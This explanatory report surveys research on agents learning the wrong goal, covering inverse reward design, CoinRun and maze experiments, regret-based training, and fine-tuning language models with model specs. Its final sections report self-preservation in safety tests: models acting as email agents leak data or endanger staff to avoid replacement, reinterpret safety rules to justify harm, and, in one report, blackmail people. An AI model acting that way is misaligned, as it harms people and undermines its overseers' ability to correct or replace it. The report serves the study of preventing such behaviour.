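| Across the lava, 6 steps | −6 | −16 | −6.5 | −16 |
| Around it, 8 steps | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A literal robot would cross the lava, and so would a robot that maximised its average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over candidate rewards is the same as planning with a single average reward, so the robot's uncertainty has no further effect. They use *risk-averse* planning instead. The robot samples candidate weights from its updated beliefs and takes the route with the best worst case. Here it goes around the lava, taking two extra steps to avoid a possible loss of 10.

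Given the robot's 5% prior, the detour is 1.5 points worse on average. The argument for taking it is that nobody had good grounds for choosing 5%. A robot that maximised its average reward would also have taken the detour if the prior had been above 20%, or if the penalty for lava had been 1,000 points instead of 10.

Sampling can also undermine the robot's caution. If the robot draws only 20 candidates, it has a 36% chance of drawing none that penalize lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got much more robust results by taking the worst case separately at each step, because one sampled candidate could then penalize one kind of terrain and another candidate a different kind.

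Worst cases also depend on where each candidate reward sets its zero. Adding 20 to the reward for every route under one candidate doesn't change which route is best under it, but may change which candidate gives a route its lowest reward. The robot therefore needs a reference point. If every candidate gives the starting position a reward of zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. Measuring rewards relative to typical behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps still had routes much like the training ones.

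### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They measured how often robots using inverse reward design and risk-averse planning entered lava, compared with a robot that took the written reward literally.

| Version | What the written reward uses | Why a literal robot may enter lava | Result with inverse reward design |
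|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | A marker for each terrain, including lava | The weight on lava made no difference in training, so it is arbitrary | Reliably avoided lava |
| Sensor disagreement | Two sensors that always agreed in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other | Preferred a target on which both sensors agreed |
| Raw measurements | A formula fitted to 50 measurements of each square | The formula gives lava an arbitrary value | About as good as with markers |
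| Classifier | A label of dirt, grass or target for each square | The classifier may label lava as the target | Much harder, and every robot did worse |

The sensor disagreement resembles the door robot's problem. If that robot could also detect whether a latch had caught, it would have found that the latch and the frame sensor always agreed in training, so the designers could have cared about either one. A risk-averse robot would therefore not count a door as shut until both signals showed that it was, and would slide the bolt on a door with a broken latch.

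The two versions without a lava marker are more realistic, because designers rarely build a detector for something they haven't thought of. In the version with raw measurements, the designer fits a reward formula to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. Many other formulas would have produced the same behaviour in training, but they assign widely different rewards to lava because its measurements are unusual. This variation is enough to make a risk-averse robot avoid lava.

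The literal robot does worse with a classifier because it labels each square separately and is fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. Inverse reward design is also harder, because it must find a formula on the raw measurements that reproduces behaviour based on labels, and work out how uncertain to be about that formula. The classifier result is probably the more important one because classifiers are common in real robots.

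### What the robot has to get right

The robot can only be uncertain among rewards that it considers possible. If it recorded terrain as red, green and blue values, for example, a weighted sum of those three numbers would be unlikely to express what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar mistake with simulated designers. The true reward depended on interactions between features, but the learner assumed a weighted sum. It became confident about the reward and then performed badly in new environments. Leaving out the right hypothesis can therefore make a robot less cautious in situations that call for caution.

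The robot also has to know which maps the designer had in mind. If it wrongly believes that Alice checked a map with lava on the shortest route, its belief that lava is costly falls from 5% to 0.002%, and it will almost certainly cross. This could easily happen with a large set of test maps, because the set might include the lava map and the robot might have crossed the lava in a run that Alice never watched. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also treat a designer's errors as independent, but a real designer may overlook the same hazard on every map.

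Even if the robot gets both of these right, it may be too cautious to be useful. A robot that avoids lava because it has never seen any will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. This matters little when 5% of the squares are new, but in a derelict warehouse where nearly everything is new, every route may have a terrible worst case. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead applies caution during training, so that the system learns less from rewards that are likely to be far from the true ones. This has a similar drawback, since the system will also learn less from a surprisingly high reward that is correct.

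### Asking the designer

A robot that can ask questions doesn't have to avoid everything unfamiliar, but it can combine asking with caution, as in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023). Mindermann and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks a $7 nonstop flight, the best available. Because the assistant never wrongly picked an overnight flight, she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and it later books one.

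Inverse reward design alone would not reveal Alice's preference, because the written reward shows only that the $7 flight was best. The assistant asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would select an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight flight. She chooses the first, and the assistant learns that she dislikes flying overnight. She would never have compared these flights while adjusting the reward, because neither was the best available. Asking which of five candidate rewards is best has only five possible answers, but comparing them in pairs can eventually reveal which of 120 possible rankings is right.

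Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers in two settings, one with 100 flights described by 20 features and one with a grid containing 20 objects. After as few as five questions, small queries led to better choices in new environments than standard inverse reward design did. But the method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, so it would not have helped with lava.

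### Choosing environments that expose mistakes

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot propose new environments while the designer is still working on the reward. The robot treats each version of the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, then picks the environment where it would learn the most from a revised reward. To find out how the designer wants it to treat lava, for example, the robot has to show the designer a map that contains some.

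They tested this on a simulated car that had to move into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward had six features, including speed, distance from other cars and steering effort. With simulated designers, the chosen environments led to better driving than random environments or the most crowded ones. Crowded roads often repeated difficulties that the reward already handled. One of the chosen environments was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward caused a crash.

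Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's institution then wrote rewards over four rounds. He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding or leaving the road, and found the fewest when the robot had chosen the environments. The robot also found cases where the car narrowly missed another vehicle without breaking any rules, which an engineer searching only for violations would not have found.

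The robot chooses from a set of environments that someone has already built or generated. He and Dragan acknowledge that their method works best if this set includes everything that could happen in deployment. For example, if the simulator doesn't include lava, the robot can't choose a map with lava.

The same approach works when people demonstrate a task instead of writing a reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose algorithm located three goals in a maze by moving the walls, also tested a version for continuous movement. Each learner saw 50 demonstrations. One learner saw them all in a single environment. The others saw them across several environments, which were either random or chosen to expose errors in the current estimate. The scores below are from 10 new environments, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

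| Task | Same environment | Random environments | Chosen environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

Choosing environments carefully helped in the maze and with the swimmer. For the other two robots, randomly varied environments did about as well as carefully chosen ones, with differences within the margin of error. In the maze, adding more demonstrations in the original environment made little difference.

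*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a demonstrator who pursues a reward slightly different from the true one. It finds that the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour, so better environments can't correct the demonstrator's mistake.

### Asking about neglected features

Demonstrators may also know what matters but fail to show it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person guiding a robot arm that carries coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes at varying distances from a laptop. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it.

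The method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the cup is always upright, the person probably meant to keep it that way. If the distance to the laptop varies widely, the robot reports uncertainty about that distance and requests more demonstrations. It then relies on the new demonstrations mainly for the laptop and on the old ones for everything else. In simulation, with 10 initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features.

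Merker and colleagues also tested the explanations on 12 people with a real robot arm. They told everyone in advance that the robot had four goals, which were to keep the mug level, keep it low over the table, and keep the arm away from the laptop and away from people. The robot then asked for more demonstrations in one of three ways. The table shows how each way changed the quality of the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best movements in the test set.

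| How the robot asked | Average change in quality | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current behaviour first | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only approach that improved the reward, although the gain was small and the differences in workload and preference were not statistically significant. The gain depended on weighting the old and new demonstrations differently. With equal weights, the reward became slightly worse (−0.017) even when the robot had named the feature. When the old and new demonstrations were weighted differently in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature may therefore help mainly by identifying what the new demonstrations are about.

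Because the robot always named the right feature, this experiment didn't test whether the method could find neglected features in real people's demonstrations. The method could also get rare cases wrong. If every latch works during the demonstrations, the latch's state never varies, and the method would probably treat that as evidence that the demonstrator was carefully controlling it.

### Guessing the intention behind a demonstration

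A robot can use a language model to guess what a person would want instead of asking. In an example from *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush. A language model compares the demonstration with the robot's default movements and suggests an intention, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters modelling clay, the language model matches the clay to the paintbrush, and the robot applies the reward it learned for paintbrushes. Matching by appearance might have paired the paintbrush with a dish scrubber instead, and matching by name might have paired it with a toothbrush.

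Amin and colleagues simulated four tasks with more than 50 new objects and measured how often each method could tell which of two movements a person would prefer. Their method scored 20% higher than the next-best one at packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and 7% higher at placing a mug and sweeping away from a spill. One alternative used the same language model without an inferred intention. The method also chose suitable objects when tested on a real robot arm, packing the clay and storing a phone with the valuables.

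The method's success depends on the language model choosing the right level of generality. "Pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies" both explain the paintbrush in the demonstration, but only the first includes clay. Because the demonstration fits both, the choice depends on the language model's inductive bias. The test is favourable because these everyday categories appear throughout the model's training text.

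The method also handles unfamiliar objects differently from inverse reward design. If the language model finds no match for an object, it labels the object a "distractor", and the robot ignores it. Suppose a person has shown the robot how to keep coffee away from a laptop. The robot would probably protect a tablet too, but it might ignore a lit candle, because candles have nothing to do with keeping electronics dry. A robot using inverse reward design would avoid the candle if the candle's measurements were unusual enough. Amin and colleagues suggest that future versions could ask the user when unsure of the intention, but the language model could be quite sure that the user wants to keep electronics dry and still overlook the candle.

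## Experiments with game-playing agents: how many distinguishing cases training needs

The formal results show that a learner may end up with the wrong goal if training never distinguishes it from the right one. They don't show how often this happens in real networks, or how many distinguishing cases would prevent it. Researchers have measured both in small video games, where they can move a coin or a piece of cheese and retrain the agent. Similar experiments on image classifiers came first.

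### Birds and backgrounds

Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, one of the standard tests, in 2019. They pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water, and a network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, so a network that used only the background would be right 95% of the time in training. It would be right only half the time on the test pictures, where each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 56 show a waterbird on land.

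Networks trained in the ordinary way use the bird to some extent, but they make far more mistakes on waterbirds on land than on landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues got better results by giving extra weight to whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the network was currently worst at. They needed to know the background of every training picture, so the method helps only designers who already suspect that the background matters.

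In Waterbirds, at least some training pictures contradict the shortcut. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a harder case, *underspecification*, in which training can produce many networks that do equally well on the available data, and that data gives no basis for choosing the ones that will work in use. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy varied much more on blurred or otherwise altered ones. Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in their games, where the training levels did not settle which feature earned the reward, so what the agent learned depended on its inductive bias.

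### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen. A program generates as many levels as the researchers want. The character starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right, but almost everything else varies between levels. Touching any obstacle in between is fatal, and collecting the coin earns the only reward. With enough levels and enough training, agents learned to play nearly perfectly.

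Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would bump into it by accident. The trained agents got the coin somewhat more often than that, so "run to the end" describes their behaviour well but not perfectly.

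They then trained more agents with the coin moved in a small share of the training levels. Moving it in 2% of levels made the agents go for the coin much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. They did not test any share between zero and 2%.

"Run to the end" could mean several things, such as "move right" or "go to the tall wall where the level stops". To separate these, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times that the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right. The agent's network has two parts, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that predicts how much reward is still to come. The critic's predictions, however, were highest when the character was touching the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. The two parts had learned different proxies from the same levels and rewards, and neither proxy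 was the coin.

In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. This is harder to call a mistake, because nothing in the set-up indicates whether the designers cared about colour or shape. The result shows that the agent favoured colour, but the designers would still have to specify which feature they wanted it to follow.

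### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order without being told the order. During training, it shared the world with a bot that always visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then substituted a bot that visited them in a wrong order. The agent kept following this bot as its score fell, even though each wrong sphere carried a penalty and the agent could observe its own reward.

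This failure is worse than the one in CoinRun in a way that regret alone would not show. An agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, the same as if there were no agent. The agent that followed the bad guide scored well below zero, though it would usually have lost nothing by standing still. Marklund and colleagues compare an outcome with what would have happened without the system, and by that standard only the second agent did harm.

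Sometimes the agent's own success creates the distinguishing case. In a grid world that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, and when a monster hits a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields nearly always worth having. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed every monster, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

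A second grid world rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not regrow once all were gone, it never recovered. Testing the clumsy agent would have revealed nothing wrong, because it could not reach any situation where chopping sustainably differed from chopping as fast as possible.

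### How a near-perfect training score can hide the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask how rare distinguishing levels can be before ordinary training stops ruling out the proxy. They scale scores to run from 0 to 1 and use four quantities:

- α is the share of training levels that are distinguishing.
- β is the share of deployment levels that are distinguishing.
- C measures the damage. On each distinguishing level, some policy that is best by the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible true score.
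- ε is the tolerance of training, which may stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best.

Their first theorem says that if α is no larger than ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true score there. The proof constructs a policy that does what is best by the proxy on every level and, on distinguishing levels, does so in a way that loses more than C. It loses nothing on the other levels, because whatever is best by the proxy on those levels is also best by the true goal. On distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, the whole score, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, that loss is within the tolerance, and training may stop at this policy.

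Suppose α = 0.01, ε = 0.05, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8. The proxy policy loses at most 0.01 in training, well within the tolerance of 0.05. In deployment it loses more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a perfect policy would score 1 on every level, the proxy policy scores at least 0.99 in training and less than 0.28 in deployment.

The same arithmetic shows how many distinguishing levels would be enough if each kind of level is otherwise the same in training and deployment. A policy within ε of the best loses at most ε/α per distinguishing level on average, and therefore at most about βε/α in deployment. The table uses the same ε and β as before.

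| Distinguishing levels in training, α | Largest average loss on a distinguishing level | Largest loss in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Raising the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1% to 5% doesn't improve the worst case, because a policy can still fail on every distinguishing level and stay within the tolerance. If designers could not raise the share above 1%, they would have to train about 90 times more precisely, to within 0.00056 of the best score, to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.05 in deployment.

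These are worst cases, because the theorem, like the ambiguity lemma, does not account for inductive bias. A learner whose inductive bias happens to favor the true goal could learn it even when α is zero.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Their second theorem concerns a different training objective, *minimax expected regret*. An adversary picks the mix of levels that maximizes the current policy's regret, and training looks for the policy that minimizes this maximum. If a policy pursues the proxy, the adversary can pick enough distinguishing levels to give it high regret, however rare those levels are in the original mix.

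By the theorem, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best true score on any deployment mix of the same levels. In the example, this limits the loss to 0.05, whereas ordinary training allowed a loss of more than 0.72. Because the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is best on every level and has zero regret on all of them. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, so a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mix, including the deployment mix. If the adversary only gets within η of the worst-case regret, the limit becomes ε + η.

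The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything. Suppose some levels hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors, and the agent can open only one. If each door is equally likely, every policy has a regret of 0.5 on those levels. A policy that also has a regret of 0.5 on a fully visible level is then no worse by the minimax standard, so the objective doesn't favor improving it there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined version of the rule could deal with this.

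Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a more obvious adversary, which picks the levels with the lowest scores, but the resulting agents couldn't play even the familiar levels well. The lowest-scoring levels are those where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so no policy can score anything. Fewer than a fifth of ordinary levels were impossible in this way, but they made up about 80% of the adversary's selection for most training mixes. An impossible level has zero regret, so an adversary that selects for high regret soon discards it.

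### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives with a simulated mouse in small mazes. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and tested the agents almost entirely on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training here means drawing levels at random from a fixed mix.

| Task | True goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
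|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they went competently to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use. In an earlier version of the keys task, which Langosco and colleagues built, the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

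The share of distinguishing levels that training needs depends on how the features are presented to the agent, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general figure. In the dish task, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, one for the cheese and six identical ones for the dish. The researchers repeated the dish grid to make the dish easier to learn than the cheese. With only one dish grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Designers of a real system seldom know which features its network will learn most easily, so they can't take the share they need from someone else's experiment.

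As the first theorem would suggest, training for longer can partly make up for having fewer distinguishing levels, because it lowers ε. In the dish task, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, ordinary training gradually stopped failing as it continued past 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

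The simpler regret-based method stores the 4,096 levels on which the agent's regret seems highest and trains only on those, while regularly sampling new levels to see whether they belong in the store. A more advanced method also edits stored levels, such as by removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variants of a rare distinguishing level already in the store. In the two cheese tasks, the regret-based methods took about twice as much computing time as ordinary training.

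When 1% of levels in the corner task were distinguishing, every regret-based method produced an agent that found the cheese, while ordinary training produced one that went to the corner. Given the exact regret for each level, the more advanced method was robust in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. Calculating exact regret requires the best possible score on each level, which the researchers got by solving every maze. For the keys task, their program compared 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests on each level. Exact regret can't be calculated this way for a task whose solution is unknown.

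The realistic alternative is to estimate regret as the agent's highest score so far on a level minus its current average. With this estimate, the more advanced method did worse than ordinary training in the keys task. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely achieved a high score there by chance. Its best recorded score was low, which made the estimated regret low, so the adversary seldom chose those levels. A regret estimate based on past performance can miss a failure if the agent has never succeeded.

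When the researchers placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in the same maze, even some agents that usually found it missed it in certain places.

### Levels nobody has built

When the share of distinguishing levels was exactly zero, most of these methods failed because the adversary had none to select. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese, the adversary filled its store with distinguishing levels and the agent learned the right goal. But they wrote that edit knowing that the cheese's position mattered. An adversary, like a robot that proposes its own test environments, can choose only from the environments that people have made possible.

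Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. With the original frame-sensor reward, the door robot's measured regret on a broken latch would be zero, so the adversary would pass over the very doors that matter. (Robots that treat the written reward as evidence are meant for this situation.)

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to get both the missing levels and the missing rewards from a language model. They trained a mouse with the cheese in or near the upper right corner, stopped two-thirds of the way through, and gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 of the mouse's runs, asking how the training might fail to teach the right goal. In 80% of queries, the answer included the problem that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then ran the mouse in mazes with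 the cheese placed anywhere, used GPT-4 Turbo to compare 1,800 pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on the results. They finished training the mouse in the original mazes with this new reward.

The mouse found randomly placed cheese more often than an ordinarily trained one in seven of ten settings, and did about as well in the other three. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't solve the mazes, which suggests that a supervisor may not need to be good at a task to judge the goal. The method didn't help when the cheese was always exactly in the corner, because any sensible reward then gives "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" the same score. The first step may also have been easier than it looks, because the experiment by Langosco and colleagues was already public and GPT-4 Turbo's training data may have included descriptions of it.

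### Asking an expert

If designers can't build the rare levels in advance, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested this in CoinRun. An agent trained with the coin at the end of the level played levels with the coin elsewhere, and could hand control to an expert agent trained on those levels. It asked for help when it was unsure which move to make, measured by how evenly it spread its probabilities over the available moves.

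Asking in this way always did better than playing alone, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent often asked only after it had made a mistake. We would expect this from an agent that has learned to run right. It runs past a coin on a ledge without hesitating, and its uncertainty rises only when running right stops working. Uncertainty about the next move is therefore a poor way to detect uncertainty about the goal. In a game the agent can often turn back, but an agent that has just locked up an unsecured building and left may not be able to correct its mistake.

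A detector that responds to anything unfamiliar might flag the coin earlier, but it would also prompt questions about new scenery that makes no difference. The method also needs an expert who knows the right action and is available during deployment. But unlike regret-based training, it doesn't require anyone to think of the rare case beforehand.

### Keeping several goals in play

*CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, tests a method based on concept extrapolation, which Armstrong described. The agent first trains on levels that all have the coin at the end. It then trains on levels where the coin has moved, but receives no information about reward there. The algorithm compares the two sets of levels and works out two reward functions that both fit the old data but differ on the new levels. It then uses a single bit of outside information to choose which one to pursue.

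With that bit, the agent went for the coin, and would turn back for it where an ordinary agent stayed stuck. One bit is very little compared with moving the coin in 2% of all training levels. It is enough because the algorithm has already reduced the possible goals to two, which it could do only because it had seen levels where the coin was not at the end. A human still has to be able to tell what the two candidate goals are.

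A "prudent" version did not use the extra bit and pursued the average of the two rewards. This suits CoinRun, where an agent can run to the end of the level and then come back for the coin. It would be less useful in the dish task, where touching either the cheese or the dish ends the level, so an agent that valued them equally would take whichever was nearer. The prudent approach works when the candidate goals are compatible, which designers can't assume. For example, a door robot that is unsure whether its owners want doors secured or left open for the cleaners can't do both.

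### Why an agent prefers one proxy to another

Designers would need fewer distinguishing cases if they could predict which proxy an agent will pick up. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them first on one object and then on a second. They then put each agent in mazes with 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which object it went to first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training had not specified how to choose between objects. A ranking of the objects, fitted to three-quarters of an agent's choices, predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

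Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with their yellow gem. Both groups used the same family of networks and similar mazes, so even small differences in how a game is drawn may determine which feature an agent follows.

Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object is worth a fixed amount. Suppose that amount is 4, all values start at zero, and colour and shape are equally easy to learn.

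| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

After the first stage, a red diamond is already worth 2 because it is red. The second stage has to add only 2 more, split equally between red and diamond. Diamond therefore ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage, while cross keeps its full value. Under the model, an agent that meets a blue cross and a blue diamond chooses the cross about 2.7 times as often as the diamond, although its most recent training was on diamonds.

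In the full model, some features are easier to learn than others, and the network can confuse one feature with another. With 57 fitted parameters, the model described 298 agents well, including some trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. The order of the stages mattered less than the small example suggests, since a variant that ignored order did almost as well. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent only once, so it's unclear how far the pattern extends. If it does extend, the number of distinguishing cases a system needs will depend on all its earlier training, and a designer who looks only at the latest stage will underestimate that number.

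Reading the policy is another way to find a proxy without a distinguishing level. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policy is a decision tree simple enough for a person to follow. In its case study, the goal was always in the top right corner of a small grid and the lava was always in the same place. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve that layout but not to look for the goal. Nobody can read the networks that play CoinRun, or larger ones, this way.

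*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent built on a language model in several grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but nothing to unlock, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When one of two paths had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time and reached the goal less often than when there was no key. Unlike the mouse, which learned to overvalue keys from mazes where they were scarce, the language model probably acquired the habit in its earlier training, from text in which keys usually open something.

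## Fine-tuning experiments with language models: what the same data teach

The agents in these games usually start training with no knowledge of the world. A language model gains a great deal of knowledge in *pretraining*, when developers train it to predict vast amounts of text. They then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. These examples don't settle how the model should behave in many cases, and what it learns from them depends on its earlier training and on whatever accompanies the examples. Researchers can measure this by keeping the examples the same and changing something else.

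### Two values from the same cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models on identical conversations about cheese. In one conversation, the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. A person might have such preferences because they like affordable things, are attached to American culture, or happen to like those cheeses. A reader can't tell from the conversations which explanation the designers had in mind.

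Both models began as copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model that had only been pretrained. Before fine-tuning the copies on the cheese conversations, Li and colleagues trained each one on machine-written documents about a different *model spec*, a developer's description of how a model should behave. One spec explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. The researchers call this training *midtraining* because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

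Each model's value then generalized to subjects the conversations had never mentioned. The affordability model's answers favored cheaper and more accessible items in art, transport and fashion, while the America model's answers were more pro-American on economic and cultural questions. The values generalized less well in models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations, so the cheese conversations contributed to the generalization.

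The documents changed each model's inductive bias by giving it a history with one explanation of its preferences, much like the history that Goodman thought favours "green" over "grue". But the designers had to know which value they wanted and describe it correctly. If they had described affordability badly, the model might have applied that description to new cases just as readily.

### From short conversations to an email agent

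Li and colleagues also used a safety test to evaluate midtraining. The model works as a company's email agent and reads in the messages that the company may replace it. It can then prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only single questions and answers, with no tools to use and no hidden threat to discover.

The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows how often the models took misaligned actions. The comparison method used the same kind of fine-tuning without the documents, on answers with step-by-step reasoning.

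| Model | Originally | Comparison method | Documents and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents also helped when the fine-tuning answers contained no reasoning, and this version still beat the comparison method on both models. Leaving reasoning out of the answers could help developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning, because training the reasoning directly might make it less informative.

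The advantage shrinks as the fine-tuning data grow. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the amount of midtraining fixed. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples to do equally well. For Qwen3-32B, the reduction was about 60-fold when the answers had no reasoning and 10-fold when they did. With the most data, Qwen3-32B did about as well when trained on reasoned answers alone as when the documents were added, but both versions were close to zero misalignment, so this test could no longer show a difference between them.

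The documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs. That would still be valuable for rare cases, for which designers lack examples. But the models were small by current standards. All the agentic tests also concerned harm that an agent does to protect itself or its goals, so they don't show whether the documents would help with an unrelated kind of rare case.

### Rules, reasons and subrules

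Developers disagree about what a spec should contain. Explicit rules are easier to check, but they may not cover the case that comes up. In Hart's park example, a keeper who knows only the rule against vehicles has little basis for deciding whether it applies to a toy car. Knowing the rule's purpose would give the keeper a reason to decide one way or the other. But a general reason may be too vague to prevent a bad decision, and a longer list of rules would cover more cases.

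Li and colleagues compared these approaches using three specs with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third divided them into many subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and the amount of training data was the same for all three.

Adding either reasons or subrules reduced misaligned actions. The difference between the two was clearer in how often the models' written reasoning reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action (see table).

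| Model | Rules only | Rules with subrules | Rules with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

This is some evidence for explaining rules, although it concerns only one kind of bad argument in one family of tests. Subrules also helped, so the results don't support leaving them out. Reasons may be less useful where they conflict, as they did in the Schiavo case.

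### Demonstrations that include the reasons

Anthropic found a similar effect when it changed the demonstrations themselves while trying to stop its Claude models from blackmailing people in fictional scenarios. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of runs, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the same evaluation.

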